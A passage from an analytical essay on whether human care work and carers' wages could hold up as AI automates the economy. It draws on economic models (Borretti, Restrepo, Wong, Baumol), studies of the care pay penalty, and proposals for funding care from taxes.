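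Susskind also describes "moral limits" on automating tasks that people think a human ought to do, whatever customers prefer, such as sentencing a criminal or making a life-or-death medical decision. Some philosophers argue that only a human can exercise moral judgment, and others that only a human can be held responsible. Another argument appeals to solidarity between the person who judges and the person judged. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues more broadly that such limits should be taken seriously because ethics concerns what makes a life go well and what people owe one another, as well as satisfying preferences.

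### How long the limits might hold

Susskind himself doubts that these limits are secure. His first objection is that people often confuse the result they want with the way they are used to getting it. Most shoppers who dealt with a friendly cashier wanted groceries, which automated checkouts also provide. Much care may be similar. A daughter who pays an aide to check that her father has taken his pills might be equally happy with a reliable dispenser that alerts her when he hasn't.

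Borretti (2026), in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, makes this case more bluntly. People think of their own work as meaningful, he argues, but as customers they want everyone else's to be cheap, fast and free of human contact. He models a purchase as a weighted sum of the things a buyer cares about, such as price, quality and human involvement. On this model, a customer picks a human carer when

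h > (Qₘ − Qₕ) + p·(Pₕ − Pₘ)

Here h is the value of having a human, Qₘ and Qₕ are the quality of the machine's care and the human's, Pₘ and Pₕ are their prices, and p is how much the customer minds paying an extra dollar. As machines improve and get cheaper, the right-hand side grows, and the customer switches to a machine unless h keeps up. Borretti expects that only people with an extreme attachment to humans would keep choosing human care. Rising incomes make switching less likely by lowering p, because richer customers mind an extra dollar less, but they don't narrow the gap in quality.

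Susskind's second objection concerns quality. Hardly anyone would insist on a human however much worse the care was, and he doubts that people will always want a human doctor's diagnosis no matter how good the machines become. Given Microsoft's results, a patient with a rare disease who turns down the machine may already be accepting a worse chance of a correct answer. Preferring human company carries much less risk, because a companion who is slightly worse at conversation doesn't endanger anyone. People are therefore likely to stop preferring humans for diagnosis well before they stop preferring them for sitting with the dying.

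Tastes may also change. Susskind suggests that people could come to value some things because a machine made them. A generation that has confided in chatbots since childhood might find a human therapist slow and judgmental. The experiments on labels can't rule this out, since they measured the attitudes of people who grew up without such machines.

One reply to these objections is that institutions need somebody to answer for what happens. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists human accountability, physical presence and customers' wish for human contact among the reasons that people may remain essential in a job. If a care home's machine gives a resident the wrong drug, the family will want a person to explain it. But accountability doesn't require many people. One nurse could answer for machines that look after a hundred patients, a job Borretti calls a "human liability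 crumple zone". Most moral limits likewise require a human to make the decisions but let machines do the hours of washing, feeding and watching.

A better reply in defence of the forecast is that care has special meaning because another human has chosen to give it, as the Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, argues. A carer who sits with a frightened patient could have gone on her break instead, and the patient knows it, whereas a machine designed to stay gives up nothing by staying. Engineers could give the next version a good bedside manner, but they could not add this kind of choice. The argument also applies to the long, ordinary hours of care where most of the jobs are.

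The argument is weaker for paid care than for care within a family. An aide with 15 minutes per visit and a full list of clients has little freedom to stay longer, and a client may reasonably think the aide comes because an employer sends her. A son or a friend who visits has much more clearly chosen to come. Some of the demand for care given by choice may therefore go to people who are not paid for it.

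### When people would rather have a machine

Some people would prefer to receive care without another person in the room. Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had participants talk about their health with a figure on a screen, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things, worried less about the impression they made, and showed their sadness more openly. A human listener may therefore be a drawback when people need to talk about shame, addiction or sexual health.

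There is little evidence on whether people would prefer a machine's help with bathing and using the toilet, and it doesn't clearly show that they would, even though a machine could spare them embarrassment and let them live more independently. In *Domestic Robots for Older Adults*, Smarr and colleagues (2014) asked 21 older people living independently which tasks they would give to a robot or a human helper. They were happy for a robot to clean, fetch things and remind them of appointments, but preferred a human for personal care such as bathing. The group was small, and none of them had a robot that could do the job. They may also have been thinking about safety rather than dignity, in which case their answers could change if robots became safer.

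## Who would pay for care, and what carers would earn

In Baumol's model, carers' pay rises because other employers compete for the same workers. A nursing home has to raise wages when a nearby factory does. If those employers can do everything with machines, they stop bidding for people, and carers' pay no longer has to keep up with the rest of the economy. Their pay then depends on how much people spend on care from humans.

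### How much spending carers would need

In the simplest case, everyone works in care and care uses only labour, so all the money spent on human care becomes pay:

average pay = (share of income spent on human care × total income) ÷ number of workers

Suppose income per worker starts at 100, of which 60 goes to workers as pay and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then raises income per worker to 1,000, adjusted for inflation.

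| Share of income spent on human care | Average pay (60 at the start) | Labour share (60% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 20% |
| 6% | 60 | 6% |
| 2% | 20 | 2% |

Carers are better off than workers are today if the share is above the break-even level of 6%, and worse off if it is below, even though the economy has grown tenfold. The labour share falls in all three cases, so a fall doesn't by itself mean that carers will be poor.

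Six percent is harder to reach than it may look. Americans already spend three times that share on health, but a good part of that money never reaches staff, and machines could take over much of the staff's work. Most of the spending would also have to come from people who own machines. In the 20% case, these owners receive 800 of every 1,000, so carers' pay depends mainly on what owners want to buy, or on what governments tax from them.

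An average can also hide unemployment. If people spend 2% of income on human care but each carer still earns 200, that spending can employ only one worker in ten. Similarly, in the formal model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), total labour income can shrink near full automation because people fill fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

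### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people will always have something useful to do because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it is efficient for people to do the work in which they are least far behind. Susskind gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should leave knitting to others, because he would have to give up time playing football to do it.

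Suppose that in an hour a machine can either write 1,000 reports or look after ten patients, while a person can write one report or look after one patient. Each patient a machine looks after means 100 fewer reports, compared with one fewer if a person does it, so people should do the caring. But six minutes of machine time provides the same care as an hour of a person's. If a machine costs $20 an hour to run, a carer can't charge more than $2 an hour, unless patients will pay extra for a human.

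Susskind accepts that comparative advantage leaves tasks for people, but points out that it doesn't guarantee a living wage. In his own models, machines can push workers into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero. Workers do better in some other economists' models, but he notes that one of the best known relies on the economy continually creating new tasks that suit people.

### Two models with opposite results

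Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns the $2 ceiling into a general result. He defines AGI as knowing how to reproduce any kind of work with a finite amount of computing. In the long run, this limits wages:

wage ≤ A × α

Here α is the computing needed to replace an hour of someone's work, and A is what a unit of computing is worth in other uses. The wage ceiling stays fixed while the stock of computing grows without limit, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

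Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work such as hospitality and crafts. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay entirely human. This refuge pays less than the wage ceiling. The work stays human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low for automation to be worthwhile.

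Workers as a group still earn more in his model than they did before AGI. A group of workers could always cut themselves off from the AI economy and produce things the old way, so they must earn at least as much by staying in it. The argument can fail if land or energy is also scarce, because buyers in the AI economy could outbid them for it. It applies only to total wages, so carers could earn less even if workers as a group earn more.

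Restrepo's model assumes that no customer will insist on a human at any price. He considers the "human touch" of a therapist or nurse, but assumes that enough computing can make up for its absence because "quantity has a quality all its own". He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless team of superhuman experts was available, or keep a sick child away from a better machine. In his model, a preference for humans therefore raises α, which raises the ceiling on pay but doesn't remove it. His argument is more persuasive for the sick child than for someone who wants company. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, although his conclusion that most income will go to the owners of computing does little to promote AI companies.

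In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that computing can't replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They say the same could hold for any service in which "humanness" is essential. They also note that people shift their spending towards services like health care and education as they get richer, which Restrepo's equations rule out. They are less confident than he is that workers would gain. His baseline for wages is an economy with no computing, and the move from today's partial automation to full automation could still make workers worse off.

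Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, distinguishes skill that can be learned from records, such as medical knowledge, from "first-personal" skill that comes from living through situations, such as noticing that a pupil has given up. In contrast to the previous view, he assumes AI has none of the second kind, however cheap computing becomes, because no training data contains the experience. Telling a patient she has cancer takes both kinds of skill, and neither can replace the other, so in Wong's account AI can't do it at all. In a call centre, a correct answer makes up for a lack of empathy, so AI takes over.

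Buyers in Wong's model are reluctant to replace these human-only tasks with other things, and each person can attend to only one interaction at a time. As computing gets cheaper, the share of spending on human-only tasks approaches 100%. This is a Baumol effect caused by a scarce skill rather than by competition from other employers. In his main scenario, the real price of first-personal skill rises to about 4.5 times its pre-AI level. The figure ranges from 2.6 to 15 depending on how many tasks only people can do, and Wong warns against treating the top of that range as a prediction.

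The two models differ mainly in the share of spending that goes to human work. In Restrepo's model, the share of income paid to people falls toward zero, but pay levels off because income grows as the share shrinks. In Wong's, almost all spending moves to human work, and pay levels off after rising to several times its level before AI. Neither economist measures how much people would spend on human care.

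A therapy chatbot has eased people's depression, and people have preferred AI's written sympathy to that of crisis-line workers. Wong's assumption that a lack of lived experience reduces a machine's output to zero therefore looks too strong for at least some care. His model fits better where the carer has to be in the room, or where the patient wants somebody who has suffered too.

### Why carers earn little now

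Carers' pay is low even while other employers still compete for workers. The median home health or personal care aide in the United States earned $17.21 an hour in May 2025, or about $35,800 a year for full-time work.

Many care jobs require little formal education, so low pay alone doesn't show that the market undervalues care. Researchers look instead for a "care penalty", the gap between carers' pay and that of similar people in similar jobs outside care. *Wages of Virtue* (England, Budig and Folbre, 2001) used surveys of 10,670 young Americans between 1982 and 1993 to compare what the same person earned in and out of care work. With education, experience, the mental demands of the job and the proportion of women doing it held constant, women earned 10% less in care work and men 5% less. For women in childcare the penalty was 41%, while nurses earned a premium.

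More recent evidence is less certain. *Gender Inequality, Bargaining, and Pay in Care Services in the United States* (Folbre, Gautham and Smith, 2023) compared full-time workers in health, education and social services with those in business services such as finance and consulting. Between 2014 and 2019, care industries paid 19% less after adjusting for education, occupation and other characteristics. Folbre (2020) found a gap of the same size between care workers and other workers classed as essential. But when the 2023 study followed people who switched industries, the gap was only 3%. Some of the 19% may therefore reflect who goes into care. The 3% is also uncertain, because it comes from about 2,250 people who changed industry within a year and were not typical of their colleagues.

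Russell argued that care work pays little because nobody yet knows how to do it well, so it adds less value than surgery. Teaching is a problem for this theory. Folbre and her co-authors cite an estimate that replacing one of the worst 5% of teachers with an average one adds over $250,000 to the pupils' lifetime earnings, far more than any teacher's annual salary. Most of that value goes to the pupils and their future employers, and the school can't charge them for it.

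Russell is partly right about knowledge, because measurable results are easier to charge for. Orthopaedic surgeons earn more than twice as much as family doctors, who also train for years. Hospitals usually include nursing in a daily fee instead of charging for what each nurse does. Better research could help carers prove what they achieve, but they would not necessarily be paid for it.

England and colleagues give a more basic reason, which is that people often need care most when they can least afford it. A baby can't borrow against her future salary to pay for a nursery, so her parents or taxpayers have to pay, and the worker's pay depends on how rich and generous they are. England and colleagues also draw a gloomy lesson from Baumol. If care becomes more expensive and nobody will cover the cost, people go without, or carers come under pressure to accept less than their skills would earn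 elsewhere.

Gender norms may also hold pay down. Many people think patience and empathy come naturally to women and so need no reward. The pay penalty for care work remains after adjusting for the share of women in the job, and it affects men too, so lower pay in women's jobs can't fully explain it. England and her co-authors suggest that people associate care with mothering more than they do other work that women usually do.

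Carers are also reluctant to withhold care. A banker can threaten to leave and take clients along, but a nurse who walks out may harm her patients, and both the law and her conscience discourage it. Some employers even see a willingness to work for low pay as a sign of dedication. Economists who doubt that care work carries a pay penalty say that carers accept lower pay because they enjoy helping people. England and her colleagues think this is part of the explanation, but point out that scientists and managers often enjoy their work too.

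Nurses are the most encouraging exception. The researchers suggest that they earned a premium because public insurance paid for much of their work and licences limited who could do it. Unions may help too. Folbre and colleagues found that the pay penalty for care occupations was about 14% among workers with union coverage and 24% among those without. These comparisons don't prove cause and effect, but they suggest that pay depends on funding and bargaining power as well as skill.

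### Paying carers from taxes

*Capitalism doesn’t care. Care as an economics of shortage* describes three ways a society can bear the rising cost of care. Buyers can pay, families and charities can do the work outside the market, or the state can pay. Relying on buyers leaves out people with little money, and care outside the market creates few paid jobs, so a forecast of mass employment in care depends heavily on state funding.

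In a 2026 essay, Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist, and Ronnie Chatterji, who became OpenAI's chief economist in 2024, argue that societies should use the gains from AI to pay for more human care. They calculate that cutting US class sizes by 20% would take about 920,000 more teachers. Giving the weakest quarter of pupils 90 hours of tutoring a year, in groups of three, would take another 400,000 people. They cite good evidence that such attention works. An experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned 11,571 pupils to classes of about 15 or 22, and those in the smaller classes learned more and were somewhat more likely to go to college.

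Together, these large programmes would employ the equivalent of less than 1% of the people now on US payrolls. If AI displaced a tenth of the workforce, governments would need to create more than ten times as many jobs to absorb those workers. Richmond and Chatterji present their figures as examples of modest first steps, and imagine going much further, to kindergarten classes of six children.

They also set demanding conditions. Schools and hospitals would have to use the time AI saves to give people more attention, instead of cutting staff or adding patients. Governments would probably have to redistribute more income, because ordinary spending would not pay for enough care. Care jobs would need better wages, stable hours and routes to promotion.

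OpenAI has an interest in this vision, since lawmakers are less likely to restrict AI if they expect displaced workers to find good jobs. The argument may still be right, and the authors say plainly that none of this is guaranteed. But they don't name a tax that would fund their "AI dividend", and AI companies would be obvious candidates to pay one.

The omission matters because many governments rely on taxing wages. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and use taxes to fund most health care and education. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, and machines take over tasks twice as fast in private industry as in public services. If governments provide as much care and education as people want at the new costs, and don't change tax rates, the deficit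 grows by nearly 1% of the economy.

Almost all of this comes from income moving from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. The Baumol effect adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. If governments instead hold services at their current level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of the economy. Services can grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

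Much faster growth makes it easier for the government to pay for care. In the earlier example, income rises from 100 to 1,000 per worker. Suppose the government taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%. At first it collects 32 per worker, or 32% of income. If the labour share then falls to 6%, it collects only 21% of income, but that comes to 212 per worker. Without changing tax rates, it could pay everybody today's wage of 60 to do care work and have 152 left for everything else. Letting carers' pay rise in step with the economy would cost 600 per worker and require far higher taxes.

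This assumes that the government can tax the income from the machines. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the new capital, the deficit can grow even if public services don't expand, because some of the profits escape domestic taxes. A country that imports its AI from American companies could therefore have little money to pay carers, even if many people were willing to do the work.

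### Whether displaced workers would push pay down

Even if there were money to pay them, office workers would not immediately become carers. Nurses, teachers and therapists need training and usually a licence, and some people dislike the work or are bad at it. Care also currently pays too little to attract people who have a choice. In the data Folbre and colleagues used, pay rose by 12% to 13% for people who left care for business services, but by only 5% to 6% for those who moved the other way.

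Displaced workers with no other options may be less particular about the jobs they take. They would probably go first to home care and childcare, where entry is easiest and pay is already lowest. Licensing would give nurses some protection, but it would also keep displaced workers out of nursing.

Carers' pay could fall sharply if many more people move into care work. If total spending on human care is fixed, doubling the number of carers halves their pay. Pay falls further if buyers are reluctant to switch between care and other goods. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people will buy twice as much care only if its relative price drops to a quarter, assuming nothing else changes. The reluctance that creates care jobs in Baumol's model therefore also lowers carers' pay when too many people want those jobs. Growth in the rest of the economy pushes pay back up, but it may come too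 slowly for people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

A minimum wage or union agreement could stop pay from falling, but fewer people would find work unless somebody also provided more money. In New Zealand, unions and community groups won higher pay for elder care workers in 2017, which the government funded. A basic income could also help by letting people turn down bad jobs, so employers would have to offer more to fill them. Carers may need some income from elsewhere to hold out for decent pay, although Russell dislikes the idea of people living on a basic income.
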